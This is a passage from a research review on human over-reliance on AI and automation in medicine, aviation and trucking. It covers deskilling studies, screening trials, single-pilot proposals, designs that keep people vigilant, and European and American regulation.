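van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable explanation. If software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. In that case, though, one would expect more adenomas with the AI on than before it came, and there were fewer. The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior", but in their reply to the letters they called the study hypothesis-generating.

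### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial came closer to a true switch-off test, because its doctors stopped using the AI completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

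| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on but seems to have taught them little. Their results in the last phase, which suggest they kept more than half of their gain, are misleading because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in that phase. If all seven had gone back to their original rates, the change in who did the examinations would alone have produced a group rate of about 36%. The doctors were also well over a year further into their careers by then, so they might have been expected to improve without the AI.

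The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Some may have ignored it, in which case it couldn't have weakened their skill. In both groups, the margin of error excludes a drop in the odds of detection as large as the one estimated in Poland. But the Norwegian trial didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and doctors may have begun to miss more of those.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. That would explain why the two results differ, but a Japanese study makes it less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Unassisted detection did not decline, and doctors with high initial rates improved. According to the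 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the team included developers of the software. The doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

Trainees may benefit more if they learn with AI from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with it got better results in their later, independent colonoscopies. But the study used past records of only six doctors, who may have differed in other ways.

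*Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians apart from the Polish study. A better test would give AI to some doctors and not others. The Polish trial assigned it by day, so every doctor used it. American veterans' hospitals have come close to this better test. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly chosen sites that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The study does not show whether doctors lost skill, but switching the AI off for a month at some of the 42 sites would help to settle that.

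### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft along a programmed route.

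The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. They flew part of the test without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. On the way to the airport, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses, although just 2 of the 16 said they ever practised flying like this. They were worse at holding an assigned speed, especially in the hurried climb after an abandoned landing.

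The pilots had much more trouble navigating without the computer. All but one could tune in a radio beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they remembered how to use the equipment. But only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven missed or misjudged the point where they should have given up the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. None of the 16 ever practised this kind of navigation.

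The pilots also had difficulty with faulty instruments. When the altimeter lagged, all of them remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters and strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 pilots followed the false reading until a stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

These thinking skills matter more for vigilance than skill at the controls, because pilots need them to supervise the computer. A pilot who can't work out where the aircraft should be is unlikely to notice when the computer takes it somewhere else, and skill at the controls helps only after the pilot has noticed. In Inside Science, Casner calls keeping track of where the aircraft should be "flat-out intellectual work". Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off but the flight director on, which exercises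 skill at the controls, the skill least likely to fade.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the test made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating, and so lost the practice they would have gained from supervising it. But these pilots may simply have been less attentive in general. The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill each had lost. A 1971 experiment they cite retested people after four months without flying and found the same pattern of strong hand-eye skills and weaker thinking skills.

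### Students who trained with an AI tutor

An AI tutor can improve how well people work without help, at least when they are beginners. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to practise removing a simulated brain tumour with an AI tutor, with a human instructor watching remotely, or with no feedback. After each operation, the tutor assessed bleeding, force and two measures of instrument movement, and gave students video instruction where they fell short. It never intervened during an operation, so the students did all the work themselves.

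After five practice operations, the students did a more realistic one. On a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert), the students taught by the AI tutor scored about half a point higher than those taught by human instructors and those not taught at all. However, another AI from the same laboratory calculated that score, and the human instructors didn't know what the AI tutor was assessing. Experts who watched the videos without knowing who had taught the students rated the AI group 4.6 out of 7 on average, the instructor group 4.4 and the untaught group 3.9, but those differences could be due to chance.

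The final operation took place in the same session, so the trial doesn't show what students would remember a month later. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis, combined only four studies, all of beginners trained for short periods.

Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, then looked for unintended changes from the AI tutoring. They compared students' first and fifth practice operations on 180 measures. Fifty-two measures changed significantly among students with the AI tutor but not among untaught students, compared with about nine expected by chance alone.

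Some of these changes made the operation safer. The AI-tutored students removed less healthy brain tissue, matching practising neurosurgeons on a measure the tutor had never assessed. But they moved their dominant hand more slowly than the surgeons and removed the tumour more slowly than the untaught students, who got faster with practice and damaged more healthy tissue.

This is almost the reverse of risk compensation, since students who had learned to be safer in a few respects became more cautious in others. One likely reason is that the tutor repeatedly prompted them to use less force or acceleration without showing them when in the operation to do so. Going slowly may suit a beginner, and the experts rated the AI-tutored students higher than the untaught students for economy of movement. But a tutor that assesses only safety and smoothness can't detect when a student has become too slow.

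### Lost skill, lost confidence or less effort

People may do worse without an aid because they have lost skill or confidence, or because they are still making less effort. Each cause should look different in the data, and people should recover from each in a different way.

| | What should change without the aid | How performance should recover |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort | People search for less time or check fewer things | Quickly, once they notice or have a reason to try |
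| Lost skill | They try as hard as before but make more mistakes, especially in steps they rarely practise | Slowly, with practice and feedback |
| Lost confidence | They hesitate or ask for a second opinion, but their first answers are as good as before | After some successes without the aid |

If AI did cause the Polish decline, its speed suggests that the doctors were trying less hard. Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits. The quick but incomplete recovery in the gauge-watching experiment also suggests that reduced effort was at least part of the problem. The navigation errors look more like lost skill, because the pilots knew that the computer was off and that researchers were grading them.

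None of these studies measured confidence. A doctor who sees a small growth but dismisses it because no software has marked it would count the same as one who never saw it.

There is little evidence on what restores performance. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI off. But the Polish doctors already did 47% of their examinations without AI, so if AI caused the decline, unassisted work alone was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian result doesn't show that performance recovered, because nobody tested the doctors without AI during the months when they were using it.

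Ordinary refresher training may not be enough for pilots. Seven of the 16 had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airline, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. They recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, and cite evidence that simulators on ordinary computers could help maintain these skills.

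Practice is more likely to work if people also find out what they missed. An endoscopist who overlooks a growth while working without AI usually doesn't find out. The software could review the recording afterwards and show the doctor anything it would have marked, much as AI Consult comments on a clinician's notes. No trial has yet tested whether this would bring unassisted detection back up.

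## Do employers turn added safety into more work?

Employers can turn added safety into more work even if no worker becomes careless. If a camera makes each mile safer, a haulier can schedule longer shifts. If software helps to find cancers, a hospital can have fewer doctors look for them. Researchers in Sweden tested using software to reduce radiologists' work in breast screening, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings with no sign of harm to patients. A study for Europe's aviation regulator could not show that leaving one pilot at the controls of an airliner for part of the flight would be as safe as flying with two. There is very little evidence about delivery quotas and driving hours. None of these cases is coaching in the strict sense, since the Swedish software sorts and marks images and the airline proposals concern cockpit automation.

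### Longer shifts or more miles

Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a year and has 10 crashes. If new cameras cut the risk per mile by 20% and nothing else changes, it will have 8. But the manager may decide that safer drivers can work longer shifts, so fewer drivers cover the same million miles. If tiredness then raises the risk per mile by 25%, the fleet is back to 10 crashes, an offset of 100%.

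The manager could also keep the shifts as they were and win more customers. If the fleet drives 25% more miles, it again has 10 crashes, but fewer per parcel than before. Some of the extra parcels would otherwise have gone in a rival's van without cameras. More work therefore reduces safety when people do it faster, are more tired or have less help, but not in itself.

An employer's choice resembles the driver's in the speed-choice model, except that the employer saves on wages while drivers and other road users suffer most of the injuries. Insurance premiums, lawsuits and legal limits on hours restrain employers, but not always enough.

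Trials of coaching could easily miss this. If researchers give cameras to a random half of the drivers at a depot and the manager then raises everyone's quota, both halves hurry equally. Comparing them would show no compensation, even if the manager raised the quota because of the cameras. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare whole depots or make the change in workload part of what they test, as the Swedish researchers did.

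### One reader instead of two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging, notes that a shortage of experienced readers makes this hard to sustain in several countries. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and most had one reader. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

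*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and their rate is the best available measure of what screening misses. The table also includes the number of readings, from an earlier paper by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, and detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

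| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Women in the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. They had decided in advance that a 20% increase would count as much worse, and the result narrowly ruled that out.

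For every 100,000 women screened, radiologists did about 91,000 fewer readings. The best estimate is that about 20 fewer women had an interval cancer, but at the unfavourable end of the margin, about 30 more did. Deciding whether that risk is acceptable requires a judgement about values as well as statistics, and the researchers made that judgement openly before they saw the results.

Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel considers real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But small cancers are also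 the most likely to be harmless, so only longer follow-up can settle this.

### How much safety the programme spent

The trial compared the old system with one that used AI and fewer readings. It had no third group in which two radiologists read every image with AI, so nobody knows how many more cancers that would have caught. If it would have cut interval cancers by 20%, for example, the actual fall of 12% would mean that the programme chose to give up 40% of the possible reduction (the offset) to cut its radiologists' reading work by nearly half.

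This seems a reasonable trade. The programme gave up the second reader mainly where the software's score was low and a cancer was least likely. It also checked for harm along the way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, enough to show that detection had not declined. And if radiologists searched less carefully because the software had marked nothing, as readers may have done in the Nottingham experiment, the cancers they missed as a result are already in the final count of 82 interval cancers.

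A second Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower, replaced one of the two readers with AI for every woman. AuntMinnie reports that AI and one radiologist did as well as two radiologists, with fewer false positives overall.

MASAI's headline results cover a reduction in the number of readings, but not what happens if a hospital also shortens the time for each one. Gommers, quoted by AJMC, an American healthcare publication, hopes that radiologists will use the saved time for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. But a hospital could instead employ fewer radiologists or screen more women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, predicts that workloads will grow because guidelines now recommend screening for wider age groups.

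Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, and the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started". A region acting alone would find it hard to notice if something went wrong. A region that screens 20,000 women a year should expect about 35 interval cancers among them. A 20% increase would add seven, which is about as much as the number varies by chance each year, and the region would have to wait two years for the count.

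### One pilot at the controls

Airbus and Dassault have asked EASA, the European regulator, to consider a similar saving on long flights. In "extended minimum-crew operations", as the industry calls them, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, and both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. Reuters' 2023 article *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* gives a labour shortage as one motive. Airbus also argues that pilots could balance work and rest better, according to the travel news site Travel Tomorrow.

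EASA commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace researchers, who reviewed the literature, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and ran two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that, in some situations, nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two.

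Their first concern is that a lone pilot might fall ill. In one simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. Existing sensors are less reliable, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. Software that checks for illogical inputs is slow to detect a problem during the cruise, because even a healthy pilot may have nothing to enter for long periods.

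The sleeping pilot is only a partial backup. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and if the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask before they can no longer act. The experiments barred the resting pilot from decisions for 15 minutes after waking, but most participants found the rule hard to follow. Several called it unrealistic, and a captain who wakes to an emergency would understandably not wait. The pilot flying alone may also need to leave for the toilet, since healthy pilots go about every two hours and the tested period of solo flying lasted 150 minutes.

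Nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions either. In one simulated failure, the pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back and they worked through the options together. One case can't show how often this would happen, but current software may not catch this kind of error.

The study did not find harm in every test. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just interrupted a period of solo flying, although the resting pilot had already been awake for up to three minutes. The study had few participants. Manufacturers had also not shared details of the systems they plan to build, so the conclusion applies to today's cockpits, and a future design could do better.

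The report's economic analysis comes close to describing organisational compensation. Rutten and colleagues expect no savings if the legal limits on pilots' working hours stay as they are, since airlines would have to pay for new systems, procedures and training. Savings might follow if regulators let crews work longer on the grounds that each pilot can sleep during the flight. The airline would then gain by using the pilots' extra rest to extend their duty hours. The study could not establish whether pilots would be less tired even without longer hours.

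EASA has responded by concentrating on new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews, and it won't consider anything else until that technology is shown to make those flights safer. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that a decision once due in 2027 has moved to 2030. The proposal is still under consideration, and in December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign that pilots' unions had started against it. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, calling smaller crews "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". The unions also have jobs to protect, but EASA's study supports their main safety argument.

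The two cases differ mostly in what researchers can test. A screening programme can randomise 106,000 women and count the cancers. Airline accidents are too rare for any trial to show a 20% increase. The regulator therefore has to rely on simulators and its knowledge of each task. A second pilot also does more than repeat the first pilot's work, whereas a second radiologist mainly rereads the same image.

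Permission to work with fewer people usually comes with conditions, which employers may stop meeting. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew exemptions that had let specially trained pilots fly some two-pilot Cessna business jets alone. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency found incomplete and falsified training records, and that 13 of 14 training providers lost their exemptions or failed to get new ones. The accident rate was twice as high with one pilot as with two. That comparison may be unfair, since people who fly alone may differ from two-pilot crews in training and the trips they make. *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026) reports that operators' groups have asked the FAA for its data.

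### Quotas, hours and staffing

Hardly anyone has measured whether employers raise quotas, lengthen shifts or cut staff after they install cameras, fatigue alarms or clinical AI. Some Australian hauliers have said they want more flexible rules on rest breaks if they use fatigue cameras, which shows interest in exchanging added safety for looser rules but not that anyone has done so. At the Kenyan clinics, visits were no shorter with AI Consult than without it. But clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics, so an increase in patients per shift that affected both groups would not have appeared in the comparison.

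Complaints from individual drivers about tighter schedules can't show whether cameras lead employers to assign more work. Delivery volumes have grown for many reasons, and a depot that buys cameras may already have been planning to expand. Fleets log stops, miles and hours for each shift, and many companies install cameras at one depot after another. Researchers could therefore check whether workloads rise at each depot soon after its cameras arrive but stay the same at depots still waiting for them. They would also need crashes per mile and per hour worked to tell whether the depot simply had more business or its drivers were under more strain.

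### Who gets the blame

When an employer reduces checking, responsibility for mistakes tends to fall on the people who still do it. In double reading, two radiologists share responsibility for a missed cancer. If the hospital instead relies on an AI triage score to send the image to a single reader, only that reader's name appears in the record. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

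Suppose a hospital raises a radiologist's daily list from 200 images to 250 without adding hours, which cuts the time for each image by a fifth. A year later, investigators examine one image in which neither the software nor the radiologist found anything. The tumour looks obvious to them because they know where it is. But many competent colleagues could have made the same mistake, since readers using the software in the Nottingham experiment also missed most of the cancers that it missed.

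Makers usually reply that they sell an aid and that the user makes the decision. They often state this in their instructions, as Samsara does for truck drivers. Employers add that professionals are free to disagree with the software and are paid to use their judgement. They are partly right. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often, and a worker who could always blame the machine would have less reason to check it. But professionals can make little use of their freedom to disagree unless their employer gives them time to examine the case.

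Employers have a stronger argument where staff are scarce. If a region can't find enough radiologists, requiring two readers instead of one with AI may mean a long wait, during which a cancer can grow. This justifies the hospital's decision to use a single reader, but it doesn't make that reader personally responsible for every cancer a second one would have caught.

To test whether a radiologist was careless in missing a tumour, an inquiry could add the image to the ordinary lists of several other radiologists, with the same software output and time limit. If most of them also miss the tumour, the cause lies in the working conditions, and disciplining one radiologist won't prevent the next case. If nearly all of them find it, the hospital has better grounds for asking what the first radiologist did differently.

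## Which designs keep people careful?

No single design keeps people careful, but some have better support than others. Emergency aids can work unobtrusively. Advice should usually come after people have made their own judgement, and people who watch for rare faults should occasionally encounter planted ones. Each of these choices takes time or money, or reduces goodwill. Most of the trials supporting them tested students or online volunteers, and few measured whether people took more risk, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI coaching.

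### Should people notice the aid?

Drivers can't exploit an aid they never notice, so an aid needed only in an emergency, such as automatic braking, can stay silent until then.

The drawback of a silent aid is that people can't tell whether it is working. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023), which sets out the technical rules for distraction warnings in new vehicles, requires the car to show a constant visual signal if the warning system fails permanently or something covers its sensor. A dash camera needs a similar signal, because a driver may take its silence to mean that all is well.

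An AI coach can't stay hidden, since its purpose is to change what people do, but its designers can make clear how little it covers. A driver who knows that the camera checks following distance only above 35 mph has less reason to trust it on a residential street.

### Reassurance and accuracy cues

An all-clear message gives people a reason to stop looking. In Kenya, many of the records that got AI Consult's green tick still contained errors. A narrower message, such as "no drug interaction found", would let clinicians carry on without implying that the software had checked everything. Similarly, praising a driver for one smooth stop is safer than giving weekly praise for a high score, because it doesn't imply that the rest of their driving was safe.

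Accuracy cues are meant to correct people's trust in the AI directly. A general cue shows how often the AI is right. A case-specific cue, such as a traffic light beside each recommendation, shows where the AI is most likely to be wrong. The trial with 72 physicians mentioned earlier combined the two.

Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and a clinician who checks them all in a hurry catches 5 of the errors. Now suppose a traffic light marks 20 of the recommendations red, including 7 of the wrong ones. If the clinician checks only those 20, but carefully enough to catch 80% of the errors among them, the clinician catches 5.6 errors on average. If the light marks only 4 of the wrong recommendations red, the average is 3.2, which is fewer than the clinician caught without the light.

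People can therefore over-rely on the cue as well as the advice. Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan, who study clinical safety, argue in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026) that medical AI is much worse at expressing uncertainty than at passing exams. A traffic-light cue may depend on that weaker ability. Trials of such cues should report separate results for cases where the light is green but the advice is wrong, because a higher average score can hide those cases.

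Warnings can also make people more aware of risks without changing their behaviour. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that uses a second AI, by default from a different company, to check each chatbot reply and flag problems such as overconfidence or flattery. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the tool for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behaviour.

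Elangovan and colleagues deliberately made the tool easy to ignore, partly because people stop noticing warnings that interrupt them too often. Users could pause it, lower its sensitivity or carry on without opening a warning, and they found it clear and minimally disruptive. They were using chatbots in everyday life, so the result may not apply to a clinician who has to acknowledge a red alert.

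### Judgement first, advice second

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty decisions. A designer can hide the AI's advice until the person has committed to an answer, impose a short wait, or show the advice only on request.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared these three designs in a 2021 online experiment in which 199 people had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. People followed wrong advice less often with the forcing designs than when the AI just gave advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between better decisions and a more pleasant system, and warns that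 too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who score low on "need for cognition" (how much someone enjoys effortful thinking). Buçinca and colleagues had also found that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more. Forcing designs may therefore be least effective for those who are most inclined to accept an answer without checking it.

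Explanations are not a dependable substitute, because people may accept wrong advice more readily when it comes with a reason. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a clinician can check a drug warning in seconds if it links to the blood result behind it, but a paragraph explaining why a scan looks normal saves a radiologist little work.

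Requiring people to enter their own judgement before they see the AI's advice takes time. If it adds 20 seconds to each of 60 decisions, it takes 20 minutes out of a shift. Limiting it to the ten most dangerous decisions cuts that to just over three minutes, but the designer then has to know in advance which decisions those are. People in a hurry can also enter a token answer to reveal the advice, much as clinicians enter a stock reason to close an alert. The method is also unsuitable for collision warnings, because people need to hear them immediately.

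These drawbacks are a reason to have AI review the work afterwards, as AI Consult does, because people then make the first judgement as part of the job instead of as an extra step. But bad advice can still lead them to change a correct judgement.

### Planting faults

People miss things they seldom find, and airports counter this with threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Many countries require such systems, which also identify screeners who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

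When targets are rare, people's decisions change as well as their attention. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looking for rare targets inspected fewer objects and became less willing to report a target. They raised fewer false alarms but also found fewer real threats.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among 11 or 12 slightly misshapen Ls. Each student did 250 ordinary searches, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback. In another session, the researchers added 50 searches with feedback. Some students did these in a single block, half of which contained a T. The others did them scattered among the ordinary searches, and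 all 50 contained a T.

Students found more of the ordinary Ts with either kind of planted search, and false alarms stayed rare. They also took about 8% longer to decide that no T was present (2.99 seconds instead of 2.76).

Later experiments limit what designers can expect from planted targets. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted that letter. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at items resembling the planted target but did not inspect more items overall. A final experiment suggested that planted targets worked by making real ones seem more common, and that feedback alone was not enough.

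A hospital that plants only obvious tumours in scans may therefore do little to help radiologists find subtle ones. To reduce over-reliance on software, it would also have to plant cancers that the software has not marked. Otherwise, radiologists could find every planted case by checking only the areas the software marked.

The number of planted cases needed is another problem. The scattered searches raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. In a screening programme with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, reaching 25% would take about 327 planted cancer cases for every 1,000 real screening cases. Reaching 2% would take about 15, which is feasible and would still quadruple the rate of cancers that radiologists see. Nobody has shown that 2% is enough.

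Even so, planting has better support than several more obvious remedies. Becker and colleagues report that a forced delay did not eliminate the extra misses that rarity causes, and that showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at did not help. In another study, filming people improved their detection overall but did not reduce the effect of rarity. Staff who are filmed may therefore try harder but still be poor at spotting something they see once a year.

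Planted faults need safeguards. A fake weapon is harmless once the screener knows about it, but a fake recommendation in a real patient's record could reach the pharmacy, so the system has to reveal the test before anyone acts on it. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that unrealistic images could make the method less effective, since screeners might learn to recognise the fakes.

### Scores and settings

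A score should cover the risk the employer cares about, but some measures should stay out of it. Drivers learn what the camera measures, so an employer who scores everything has no independent way to tell whether they are driving more safely. Randomly chosen video, as in the NIOSH trial, gives the employer one. Drivers may distrust unscored checks and feel spied on unless the employer tells them what it records and promises not to discipline anyone over it. Rewards that rise with each point give drivers a reason to keep improving after they would have met a fixed target.

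Who can loosen the settings matters as much as the settings themselves. Under the European distraction rules, the driver can switch off the warning or the whole system, but it must come back on each time the car starts. This is a sensible compromise because a driver whose sunglasses cause constant false alarms can silence them for one trip without turning the warning off permanently.

A workplace coach could let drivers make adjustments that don't weaken it, such as choosing a quieter sound or an earlier warning. Switching off emergency braking or lengthening the time allowed for looking away should require a manager's approval and leave a record. Managers need limits too, because they can improve a fleet's scores by shortening the gap that counts as tailgating. If drivers can't adjust the system at all, they may physically disable it, as the truck drivers who blocked their cameras did. Attention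 reminders need particular care, because drivers learn to satisfy those that escalate slowly.

### What European law requires

Distraction warnings are already compulsory in new European vehicles, but the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk AI.

| European rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Distraction warning in newly approved vehicle types | 7 July 2024 |
| Distraction warning in all new vehicles | 7 July 2026 |
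| AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, including employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The car must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. Difficult conditions can add another 1.5 seconds. At 90 km/h, a car travels about 88 metres in 3.5 seconds. Research published by the European Commission indicates that crash risk rises significantly once a glance away lasts more than two seconds, so the legal limits are lenient.

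The rules also allow the weaknesses that investigators found in Ford's BlueCruise. The system must ignore an upward glance of less than 0.05 seconds, but the manufacturer decides whether to ignore longer ones, so a brief glance could still reset the timer. The rules cover only looks towards the lower part of the cabin, so the system need not respond to a phone held up in front of the windscreen.

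The Commission explains in the *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.7.2023* (2023) that it chose these limits because the technology was immature and the requirements had to be attainable. It plans to add requirements by July 2027 that cover repeated short glances and distraction that doesn't involve the eyes. The current rules also limit what the system records and forbid it to identify the driver, so employers can't rely on it to score drivers.

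The AI Act covers coaching at work more directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, which probably covers a camera that scores drivers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system.

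For a coaching camera, however, the person overseeing the AI is usually the manager who reads the scores, so Article 14 does more to stop a manager trusting a bad score than to stop a driver trusting a silent alarm. With diagnostic software, the clinician is the overseer, so the duty covers the person who might over-rely on the AI. But Elangovan and colleagues found that being aware of over-reliance does little to prevent it, and the article sets no maximum rate at which people may follow wrong advice.

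These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The duties, including human oversight, have not changed for the listed uses, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. They were delayed partly because technical standards were missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers still have no official standard for showing that human oversight works.

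### The American rules for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which clinical software to regulate as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, must support a professional's decision, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its advice.

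FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (issued 6 January 2026, replaced 29 January) explains how the agency applies these conditions. FDA argues that urgency makes automation bias worse, so software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't qualify for the exemption. For example, software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack may be exempt, but software that predicts one within 24 hours is not. Programs that read mammograms are still regulated as devices because they analyse images.

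The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA used to expect a list of options. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, it does not intend to enforce the device rules.

Supporters have a good argument. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that critics thought the old policy made developers invent choices where guidelines pointed to one best treatment. The experiment by Shi and colleagues also suggests that a list from the same AI may be poor protection. Another law firm, Cooley, objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, from 2004. That is thin support for a rule, but the newer experiments with physicians and radiologists show that the concern is sound.

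Opponents such as Goodman and Morgan expect many generative AI tools to reach clinics without the FDA approval they would probably have needed. They also argue that making advice explainable is not enough, because researchers still don't know how much information to give doctors, when to give it or how to present it. The evidence on explanations supports this argument. Companies hold most of the data that could answer these questions and can refuse to share it.

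FDA also gives examples of a single appropriate option but no general test for identifying one, so developers will often be the first to judge their own products. The agency revised the policy without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for a change of this size.

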